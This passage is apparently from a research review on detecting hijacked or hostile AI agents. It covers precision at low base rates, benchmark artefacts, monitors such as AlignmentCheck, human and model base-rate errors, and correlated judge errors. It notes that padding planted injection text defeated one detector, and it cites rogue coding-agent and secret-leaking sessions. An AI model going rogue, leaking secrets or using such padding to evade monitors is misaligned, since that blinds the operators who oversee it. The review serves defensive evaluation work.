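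Harmless agents also look things up before they write an email. Depending on the model, 24.7% to 57.6% of their sessions showed the same sequence, so when 1% of all sessions were under attack, at most 3.85% of the flagged sessions were attacks. Checking the recipient as well didn't solve the problem, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter.

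A test with too many hard negatives makes a detector look worse than it would be on ordinary traffic. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the false-alarm rate to the mix of benign cases that the detector will process in actual use.

### Why false alarms increase in new surroundings

Recalculating precision for another base rate works only if the two error rates stay the same, and they often change when a detector is used in a new setting. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of tools, as if the detectors had never seen them. With all 103 names hidden, the simple detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the neural network's from 4.5% to 73.7%. Even if the simple detector then caught every attack, its precision at a 2% base rate would be only about 3%.

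The simple detector counts calls to each tool from its training data, so a session with only new tools produces a row of zeros. No training session had produced such a row, and the detector's formula happened to treat it as a sign of attack. In tests on a whole domain of new tools, this multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, whatever the agent had done. The neural network had a similar weakness. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely fixed it, and the false-alarm rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

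False alarms also rose in a detector that can handle unknown tools, so unknown tools were not the only cause. This detector converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, which lets it process tool names that were not in its training data. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% when it moved to web tasks after training on other domains.

New users can also raise the false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in a curated collection of instructions. On benign prompts from real chatbot users, one detector had a false-alarm rate of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. Using real prompts to choose the threshold lowered the rate to about 5%, but on one model it also reduced the average detection rate from 97% to 57%.

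The text that agents exchange with their tools differs even more from ordinary writing. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. At their default settings, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. One detector flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of the tool outputs on one benchmark and 67% on the other. Another gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change.

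Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark also tended to do so on the other. This is useful because false alarms are much easier to measure than missed attacks. An operator can measure them by running a detector on its own agents' harmless traffic, without any examples of attacks.

### Near-perfect scores

The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested include one that only counts words and pairs of words. On AgentDrift, it had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on 825 benign sessions. It did this well because each type of session had its own template, and the templates left traces in the text. For instance, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary benign sessions in the training data but in less than 5% of hijacked ones.

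AgentDojo, the other benchmark in the study, consists of recorded runs by real models on simulated tasks. Five fixed pieces of attack text appeared in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of its benign ones. Searching for those five would give an AUROC of 0.998. But every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, where guessing gives 0.50.

Tests can also overstate a detector's performance when its training data resembles the test data. Liu found that the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. None of the test attacks were among them, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. The detector that did best on both agent benchmarks caught 82% and 100% of attacks at the same false-alarm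 rate. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, but the training data did include similar text.

Attackers can exploit accidental cues. Hijacked sessions in AgentDrift tended to have short tool outputs, and adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced the simple detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

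### A monitor that works on new data

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better on AgentDojo. It had not trained on either benchmark and does not read tool outputs. Instead, it asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and flags the session if any action doesn't. Abbasi and colleagues tried it with two models:

| Model | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
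|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The two versions rank sessions almost equally well, but one has more than three times the precision of the other. The higher figure is based on only about 15 false alarms among 392 benign runs, so its 95% interval is 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the version with Claude had slightly lower precision, 5.4% against 7.3%. Meta had also evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be too high.

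Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. AgentDrift is synthetic, and their attackers don't adapt to the detector. The detectors review finished sessions, so catching an attack does not prevent it. Most of the detectors are also simple models built for the study, and some of the systems in the eleven audited papers may perform better.

### Tests with fewer attacks

A few evaluations from 2026 use lower attack rates. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on 7,935 coding-agent sessions, and the agent goes rogue in 8.1% of them. A language model acting as judge reached a precision of about 60%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 17. This is a good result, but the sessions were generated for the test, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the same judge would have a precision of less than 2%.

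A guard with 847 text patterns caught 86% of the rogue sessions in the same study, but its precision was only 8.9%, compared with 8.1% for picking sessions at random. More than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misconduct, also assumes a base rate of 8%. By its standard, a useful monitor misses at most 25% of cases and has at least 70% precision, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less. None of the models met this standard.

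Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a detector on conversations in which one agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret. Before each response, the detector read the second agent's internal activity to predict whether it was about to reveal the secret. Only 38 of 1,825 responses, or 2%, did so. The detector had an AUROC of 0.98 and caught 82% of the leaks, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Stopping the agent at every alarm would have interrupted most of the harmless conversations.

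The lowest alarm rate on real traffic is 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a detector that Anthropic ran on its production traffic to catch jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 1 in 2,000. People also spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the detector, and none of them found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

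This shows that a strong detector can have a very low false-alarm rate outside the laboratory. But if 1 exchange in 10,000 were an attack, at most 20% of the exchanges it flagged would be attacks, even if it caught every attack.

### What a usable report states

A usable test report gives both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, at a threshold chosen without the test data, with a confidence interval for each. The interval matters most when there are few errors. A detector that raises no false alarms on *n* benign cases could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 3/*n*, because a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of raising none. The word-counting detector's perfect record on 825 sessions could therefore hide a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that would mean a precision of about 2%. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000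 takes about 30,000 benign cases with no false alarms.

The report should also describe the benign cases, including where they came from, what share were hard negatives and how often the detector flagged each kind. It should break down the detection rate by type of attack, since a detector with a good average can still miss almost every attack of one type. The false-positive rate also depends on the unit of analysis. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo, but this would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

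Since the base rate is rarely known, precision should be given for several. The number of alarms per 1,000 cases shows how much work they would cause. For AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDojo, the figures are:

| Base rate | Alarms per 1,000 sessions | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 123 | 88 | 72% |
| 2% | 55 | 18 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 39 | 0.9 | 2% |

However rare attacks become, the number of alarms never falls below about 38 per 1,000 sessions, because benign sessions alone produce that many.

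## How people and language models misread alarms

Knowing a detector's precision helps only if whoever receives an alarm takes that precision into account. Most research on whether people do this involves doctors, who face the same problem when a patient tests positive for a rare disease.

### What doctors answer

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals a question, reprinted in Johnson and Tubau's *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015). If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, "assuming that you know nothing about the person's symptoms or signs"?

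The expected answer is 2%, because 1,000 people would include one who is ill and about 50 healthy people who test positive. Only 18% of the group gave that answer, while 45% said 95%.

Some of the doctors may have taken "false-positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false, in which case 95% would be correct. The missing detection rate can't explain the error, because the 2% assumes that the test catches every case, and a test that missed some would make the right answer even lower.

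Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine*, reported a similar result for mammograms. The woman in the example had a 1% chance of cancer before the test, which detected 79% of cancers and wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless lumps. Her chance of cancer after a positive result was about 8%. Roughly 95 out of 100 doctors estimated it at around 75%, though Eddy described the sample as informal.

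The error has not gone away. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family doctors in Istanbul. The doctors estimated the chance of disease in six typical cases before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They also answered a question much like the one from 1978, which supplied the prevalence and the test's accuracy. This table gives their median answers, with the correct ones in brackets:

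| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (2.5–8.7%) | 10% (0%) |
| Cervical cancer | 5% (0.01%) | 50% (0.14%) | 5% (0.003%) |
| Colorectal cancer | 5% (0.06%) | 40% (0.74%) | 5% (0.02%) |
| Pneumonia | 20% (5%) | 85% (6.2%) | 10% (4.1%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 40% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8.3%) | 10% (0–0.1%) |
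| Covid-19 | 80% (45–56%) | 99% (95%) | 50% (0.04%) |
| Hypothetical disease | supplied | 95% (2%) | 5% (0%) |

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows that the doctors judged fairly well how much a positive result should change their cancer estimates, but started from base rates between about 30 and 500 times too high. For colorectal cancer, their median answers imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 13, and the correct factor is 12. For cervical cancer, their factor is 19 and the correct one is 14. For breast cancer, their factor is 9, at the low end of the range that the evidence allows.

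This is a different error from ignoring the base rate, because a doctor can reason correctly from a wrong figure. But the last row shows that the median answer was still 95% when the question supplied the correct prevalence.

The doctors also gave negative results too little weight. For all three cancers, the median estimate after a negative result was the same as before the test, although such a result should have cut the risk to a third or less.

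The correct answers for infections are less certain. Ataç and colleagues had to use some international data, and in their figures a positive chest X-ray raises the probability of pneumonia only from 5% to 6.2%, which would make the X-ray nearly useless. They also acknowledge that technical terms in the hypothetical question may have confused some doctors.

### Why people say 95%

One explanation is that people reverse a conditional probability. They mistake the chance that a hostile counterpart will set off an alarm for the chance that a counterpart that sets off an alarm is hostile. In the million-counterpart example, the first is 99% and the second is 1%. Similarly, most professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play professional basketball.

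Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) list the most common wrong answers to such questions in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*. Some people give the detection rate, as this explanation predicts. Others subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives the score Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts. That score is a reasonable way to grade a forecaster, but it is not the chance that a forecast is right. Still others give the base rate, as if there had been no test.

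Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge by resemblance. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they gave participants short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants learned that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. This difference should have changed the odds by a factor of more than five, but both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers. Participants did use the proportions when they had no sketch.

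Judging by resemblance would be a particular problem with hard negatives, which are benign cases that look hostile. For example, a judge who goes by appearance would treat a bug report that quotes a prompt injection as an attack.

Johnson and Tubau put more weight on a failure to see how the groups fit together. The hostile agents that set off an alarm are a small part of all the agents that do, and those are part of the whole population. Someone who pictures these nested groups can get the answer without knowing Bayes' rule. Percentages make the nesting hard to see, because 99% of the hostile group and 1% of the benign group look comparable even when the benign group is 10,000 times larger.

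### Counts instead of percentages

Natural frequencies are whole-number counts from a single population, like those in the table of a million counterparts. In Johnson and Tubau's example, 10 of 100 people have an infection, and 6 of those 10 test positive. Of the 90 who are not infected, 18 also test positive. So 6 of the 24 people who test positive are infected. The percentage version gives a base rate of 10%, a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which the reader has to combine.

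Whole numbers help little more than percentages do if they leave out the base rate. For example, "60 of 100 infected people and 20 of 100 uninfected people" makes the two groups the same size, so it doesn't show how common infection is.

Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Casscells question with natural frequencies, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the two formats across a range of problems. Feufel and colleagues tested 577 medical students before and after an hour of training in turning percentages into counts. The share of correct answers was much higher with counts:

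| Experiment | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Casscells question, original and rewritten | 18% | 72% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | 16% | about 50% |
| Feufel and colleagues, before training | 36% | 68% |
| Feufel and colleagues, after training | 64% | 89% |

The table makes the size of the benefit look more certain than it is. Different people answered the two versions of the Casscells question, and the rewritten version also added that the test never misses a case and that the people tested were chosen at random.

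Feufel and colleagues used a different problem for each format. The one with percentages was about poisonous mushrooms, and the one with counts was about a town where exactly half of 1,000 people sing in a choir. In the choir problem, students had to work out how likely a randomly chosen man was to be a member. Because members and non-members are equal in number, a student who ignored the base rate could still get the right answer. The 68% therefore doesn't show that students can handle a rare target.

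In a fairer comparison of teaching methods, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to a 15-minute video on either natural frequencies or the usual formula. Right after the video, the groups got 87% and 86% of the answers right. A month later, they got 72% and 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Training with counts did seem to help students who had never studied the topic. A month later they got 75% right, against 59% for similar students who had watched the formula video. The researchers picked out this subgroup afterwards, so the result needs to be replicated. Both groups did well even before training, with 69% correct, but the questions were multiple choice with four options.

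### The dispute over the fallacy

Koehler's *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996) reviewed this literature and concluded that people almost always give base rates some weight. They give them more weight when they have learned them from experience, when the problem uses counts, and when the base rate is reliable compared with the other evidence.

Koehler also objected to treating the textbook answer as the only rational one. A textbook problem states the base rate as a certainty and assumes the patient is a random member of the population. But real patients usually see a doctor for a reason, and published rates may be out of date or come from somewhere else. A doctor may also say "95%" because missing a cancer seems much worse than ordering another test, which is a judgment about harm rather than probability.

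Some later evidence supports Koehler. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2019), 294 people learned that one of two hospital workers had performed surgery, then judged which was the doctor and which was the nurse. They gave their own estimates of the base rates, and their final answers were close to what Bayes' rule implied. People seem to reason much better about familiar jobs than about a percentage in an invented disease problem.

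But uncertainty about the base rate can't justify an answer of 95% to the Casscells question. That answer would be right only if nearly half of the people tested were ill. A doctor might reasonably doubt the figure of 1 in 1,000, but not by a factor of almost 500.

Giving the base rate some weight is also not enough when the target is very rare. In the cab problem, a person who ignores the base rate says 80% when the answer is 41%, so a partial correction brings them close. In the million-counterpart example, someone who lowers their estimate from 99% to 50% is still about 50 times too high.

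The conditions that help people use base rates are mostly missing when they screen agents for a few hostile ones. If 1 agent in 10,000 is hostile, someone could screen thousands without meeting one, and they have no reliable published rate to use instead. Koehler's criticism refutes the claim that people have no sense of base rates, but it gives little reason to trust their intuition about rare attackers.

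### Missing what is rare

People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in images similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

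Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. This was true of newly trained airport screeners looking for weapons. In another study, researchers slipped mammograms that showed cancer into a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare. The readers missed more than twice as many of these cancers as they did when they saw the same images in a set where cancer was common.

Searchers miss rare targets partly because they stop looking too soon. After a long run of empty images, they spend less time on each one before deciding it is empty. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. This stricter standard is reasonable when misses and false alarms are equally harmful, since an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a weapon if weapons are rare. It is a bad policy when a missed weapon could bring down a plane.

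Telling searchers how likely the next image is to contain a target doesn't remove the effect, which seems to depend on what they have recently seen. A period of searching with many targets and good feedback reduces later misses. Airports use a related method, adding fake weapons to some of the images.

The prevalence effect complicates the calculations in earlier sections, which assumed a fixed detection rate. If a person makes the final decision, that rate may fall as attacks become rarer. In the luggage experiment, it fell from 93% to 70%.

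### Ignoring alarms

Many operators wait for an alarm and decide whether to respond, rather than searching for targets themselves. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This works very badly when precision is low. In the million-counterpart example, an operator who did this would check about 1% of the alarms and, if they chose which to check at random, would find only about one of the 99 hostile counterparts that the detector had flagged.

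*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* looks at people who have to judge every alarm. In one group, 50% of the security alerts were false, and in the other, 86% were. The 86% group did not miss more of the true alerts, but its median precision was 47% lower and its median working time was 40% longer.

The second group's lower precision doesn't necessarily mean that it judged worse. An analyst whose verdict of "true alarm" multiplies the odds by 5 would have a precision of 83% in the first group and 45% in the second, a drop of almost the same size as the one observed. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms affect the people who examine them. A short experiment also can't show whether an analyst would stop paying attention after months of false alarms, which was Axelsson's worry.

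### Seeing threats everywhere

As real threats become less common, people may start to count milder things as threats. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people whether each dot in a long series was blue or purple. When the share of blue dots fell from a half to about 6%, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when the researchers warned them about it and paid them to resist.

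As threatening faces became rarer, participants also judged more neutral faces to be threatening. In another version, people who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject proposals they would have accepted before.

This looks like the reverse of the prevalence effect, where people became less willing to report a rare target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reproduced both results and traced the difference to feedback. People became stricter about what counted as a target if they were told after each decision whether they had been right, and looser if they were not told.

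It is hard to say which way a screener's judgments would drift, because screeners may learn about many of their false alarms but few of their misses, and neither experiment had such lopsided feedback. Lyu and colleagues' result suggests that if nobody checks the verdicts, harmless agents will look more suspicious as hostile ones become rarer.

### Language models and probability problems

An AI agent may have to interpret alarms itself, and its language model learned from text by people who make all these mistakes. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several older models on ten classic questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. This suggests that the errors shrink as models improve. However, the item on "base rate neglect" is the Linda problem,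 which tests a different rule of probability by asking whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on questions with and without a feature that tends to mislead people. The feature shifted answers to judgment questions by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Asking the models to avoid bias slightly reduced their accuracy on these questions. The judgment score combines base-rate problems with questions about sunk costs, irrelevant starting numbers and a preference for the status quo, so it doesn't measure base-rate neglect separately.

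The most direct test is Vitali and Banaji's *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which repeated Cao and colleagues' hospital experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, collecting 420 responses from each. The models estimated how likely the man was to be the doctor, before and after learning who had performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Their updated answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their other estimates.

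This result is weaker evidence about how models use base rates than it seems. In at least 99% of the responses, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who performs surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate, and a model that ignored the base rate completely would have given the same final answer.

Just after the models had solved a problem about pilots, Vitali and Banaji also asked them to judge a person who had faced a similar problem. Told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, this person said the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, Claude's median rating was 1 and GPT-4o's was 2, while human participants' medians were 3 or 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models gave low ratings to someone who had reasoned as they had.

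The charge is weaker for the models than for people. If nurses never perform surgery, as both models had said in the earlier experiment, the man and the woman are certainly both doctors, and the models were right to call the person's statement inaccurate. Their rating of it as extremely unfair is harder to explain. The models may object to base rates about men and women in particular, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would object to base rates about hostile agents.

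### Telling a model how rare the target is

Solving a probability problem is different from using a base rate while doing another task. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, asked GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B to pick out relevant papers for five literature reviews. The share of relevant papers ranged from 2.9% to 53% across the reviews. In some runs, the instructions included the true share.

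That sentence made little difference. When the models judged papers one at a time, it changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review. These changes brought no clear improvement. When the models judged papers in batches of 20, it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions.

This isn't necessarily base-rate neglect. If an abstract makes it obvious whether a paper is relevant, the base rate shouldn't change the verdict. It should matter for doubtful papers, but Hida and colleagues did not analyze those separately.

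Judging papers in batches had a much larger effect, changing up to 27% of Llama's decisions in a single review. Llama accepted more papers in the four reviews where relevant ones were uncommon, and far fewer in the one where about half were relevant. It may have tended to accept a moderate share of every batch. A screening agent that did the same would flag too many agents in a harmless group, much like the people who saw threats in neutral faces. However, only one review had a high share of relevant papers, and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent pattern in the other four.

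### How models judge others unprompted

When an agent meets a stranger, usually nobody presents the situation as a probability problem, so the agent has to remember unprompted that hostility is rare. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, come closest to testing what a model assumes in such a case. The models they tested read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and then rated the doctor's possible motives for reporting it or keeping quiet.

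Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1, saw less intent to harm in a doctor who reported fraud than human participants did. In free-text answers about a similar story, people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues 8.5% to 16.3% of the time, compared with at most 1% for Gemma. Measurements of Gemma's internal activity gave no sign of a harsher view than the one in its answers.

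Gemma named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers when one sentence about a grudge was added to the story. An irrelevant sentence of the same length left the share at 7% or less.

This pattern could come from sound reasoning that combines a low base rate with strong evidence, or from judging by resemblance, because the grudge makes the employee look like a typical villain. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't establish how often whistleblowers with a grudge act from malice. It also concerns a human's motives and contains no alarm.

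Other experiments record how agents judge one another, but do not test whether they account for how rare hostile agents are. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents worked for different employees, some of whom had secrets. A language model searched 410 agent records for moments when one agent came to doubt another's honesty. The model had no information about which agents were lying, so the results show how often agents were suspicious but not how often they were right.

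*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how well models revise their beliefs during games with hidden information. The models' revisions roughly followed Bayes' rule early on but got worse over long interactions. The measure covers only changes in belief, so a model that started with a very wrong base rate could still score well.

No published experiment seems to have varied how rare hostile agents are and checked whether a model's response to an alarm changes accordingly. An experiment could show a model the same alarm about the same counterpart, but vary how common hostile agents are in the population. With the detector from the million-counterpart example, the model should estimate a 99% chance that the counterpart is hostile if half of all counterparts are, but only a 1% chance if 1 in 10,000 are. Some versions should state the base rate, and others should leave the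 model to infer it from earlier encounters. The experiment would also need to record what the model does next, since a model could correctly put the risk at 1% and still treat the counterpart as an attacker.

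## What happens when an agent meets many counterparts

The experiments on how people and models interpret alarms mostly test one judgment at a time. But an agent in an open setting keeps meeting strangers, so its detector keeps making mistakes, and the strangers are also screening the agent.

Suppose an agent meets 10,000 counterparts, 10 of them hostile, and its detector flags 90% of hostile counterparts and 1% of benign ones. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is assumed, and falls between the rates researchers measured on GitHub and on Moltbook. The detector flags 9 hostile counterparts and about 100 benign ones, so its precision, the share of flagged counterparts that are hostile, is about 8%.

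### What grows with each encounter

The number of false alarms grows with the number of encounters, and so does the chance of at least one. Write *f* for the false-alarm rate, as before. A benign counterpart passes without an alarm with probability 1 − *f*. If the detector's mistakes are independent, *n* benign counterparts all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which gives:

$$\text{chance of at least one false alarm} = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

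Precision stays the same however many counterparts the agent meets, because it depends only on the base rate and the likelihood ratio.

| Counterparts met | False alarms, on average | True alarms, on average | Chance of at least one false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.09 | 63% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 | over 99.99% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 | practically 100% | 8% |

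A short trial can therefore make this detector look flawless. An operator who tries it on 50 benign counterparts has a 61% chance of seeing no false alarms. The detector's hundredth alarm is as likely to be correct as its first, even though the detector may seem to have deteriorated by the time the agent has met 10,000 counterparts.

Avoiding false alarms altogether is much harder than reaching a useful precision. The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 195,000 to have a 95% chance of raising no false alarms among the 9,990 benign counterparts, whereas a rate of 1 in 1,110 is enough for half of its alarms to be true.

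### Coincidences in mass surveillance

The same formula underlies a result about surveillance. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

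With that threshold, a false alert is practically certain in a city of a million. The system accepts any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person matches 5 on average, so about 226 innocent people in a million reach 15 by coincidence. The threshold sounds extremely cautious because the chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10³⁵.

Collecting more data rapidly increases the number of false alerts if the threshold stays the same. With 2,000 attributes, an innocent person would match 10 on average, and the same calculation gives about 83,000 false alerts per million people, roughly 370 times as many as before.

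Pollanen's conclusion that no change of threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale is more pessimistic than the model supports. Raising the threshold from 15 to 24 would cut the false alerts at 2,000 attributes to about 120 per million, although the system would then miss any real target with fewer than 24 matches.

"Failure" here mostly means at least one false alert, which is a poor measure of precision. Suppose the original system catches 90% of its targets and 1 person in 1,000 is a target. A city of a million then produces 900 true alerts and 226 false ones, so precision is 80%. It would also be 80% in a city of ten million. But if each city has only 10 targets, precision is 4% in the smaller city and 0.4% in the larger one, because the larger city's base rate is ten times lower.

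Pollanen notes this difference and treats a fixed number of targets as the main case. Which case applies to an agent among strangers depends on whether the number of attackers grows with the population.

The number of false alerts also depends on how closely the system watches each person. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighborhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents. The system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone with three or more matches. Residents have a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute in the first neighborhood and a 2% chance in the second, which is watched more heavily. The first neighborhood gets about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300. By the same reasoning, a benign agent that leaves many records would trigger more false alerts than one that leaves few.

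Pollanen calculated these results by assuming that one person's matches are independent of another's, and did not test them on a working surveillance system. Pollanen argues that shared causes, such as a large gathering, would make at least one false alert more likely. That is true if the gathering gives people more matches on average. If it only makes their false alerts coincide, at least one false alert becomes less likely, because the same number of alerts falls on fewer occasions.

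### A benign agent and its 100 screeners

Whether errors coincide matters even more to the agents being screened. Suppose 100 agents screen one benign agent, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The benign agent gets one false flag on average, but that average is the same in two very different situations. The screeners may make their mistakes independently, or they may all make the same mistake because they use the same detector and see the same behavior.

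| False flags a benign agent gets | Independent errors | Same detector, same behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99% |
| 1 or 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 3 to 99 | 8% | 0% |
| All 100 | practically 0% | 1% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 |

If the screeners' errors are independent, 63% of benign agents get at least one false flag, but nearly all benign agents can still deal with at least 95 of the 100 screeners. If the screeners share a detector, 99% of benign agents are never flagged, but the other 1%, about 100 agents in the example, can't deal with any of the screeners.

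The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If each of the 10 hostile agents approaches all 100 screeners, they get through about 100 times in total, whether the screeners make independent errors or share a detector. With independent errors, each agent gets past about 10 screeners. With a shared detector, one agent gets past all 100 screeners and the other nine are always stopped.

Computer scientists and philosophers have studied the shared case as "algorithmic monoculture", mainly in hiring and lending. In tests on standard fairness datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that when decision-makers trained their systems on the same data, individuals were more likely to get a bad outcome from every system. When the systems shared a pretrained model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

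In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is exaggerated. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. They accept that varied algorithms would give people more chances if every firm hired everyone above a certain score, but think this is unrealistic because firms would have to create more jobs.

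Screening for hostile agents is much closer to the case they set aside. An agent can deal with every counterpart that doesn't set off an alarm, so accepting one doesn't mean turning another away. Their defense of a shared algorithm therefore doesn't work here, although mistakes are still easier to find and correct when they all come from one algorithm.

Choosing the most accurate detector doesn't necessarily help the group. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when firms screen job or loan applicants, sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of their decisions, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm alone.

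### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many agents will use language models to judge strangers, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. Studies of models judging text suggest that the models' mistakes overlap a great deal.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges to pick the better of two answers. The judges were five freely available models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between their errors, written *ρ*, was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

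$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

For these ten judges, the result is 3.5. Three leading commercial models from different companies were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Using different companies' models made little difference to how much their errors overlapped. Errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller open model's was much lower, at 0.07. But adding the open models didn't guarantee better decisions. On the main dataset, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

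Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, but if their errors had been independent, it would almost always have been right.

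Some of those mistakes may be defensible. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.

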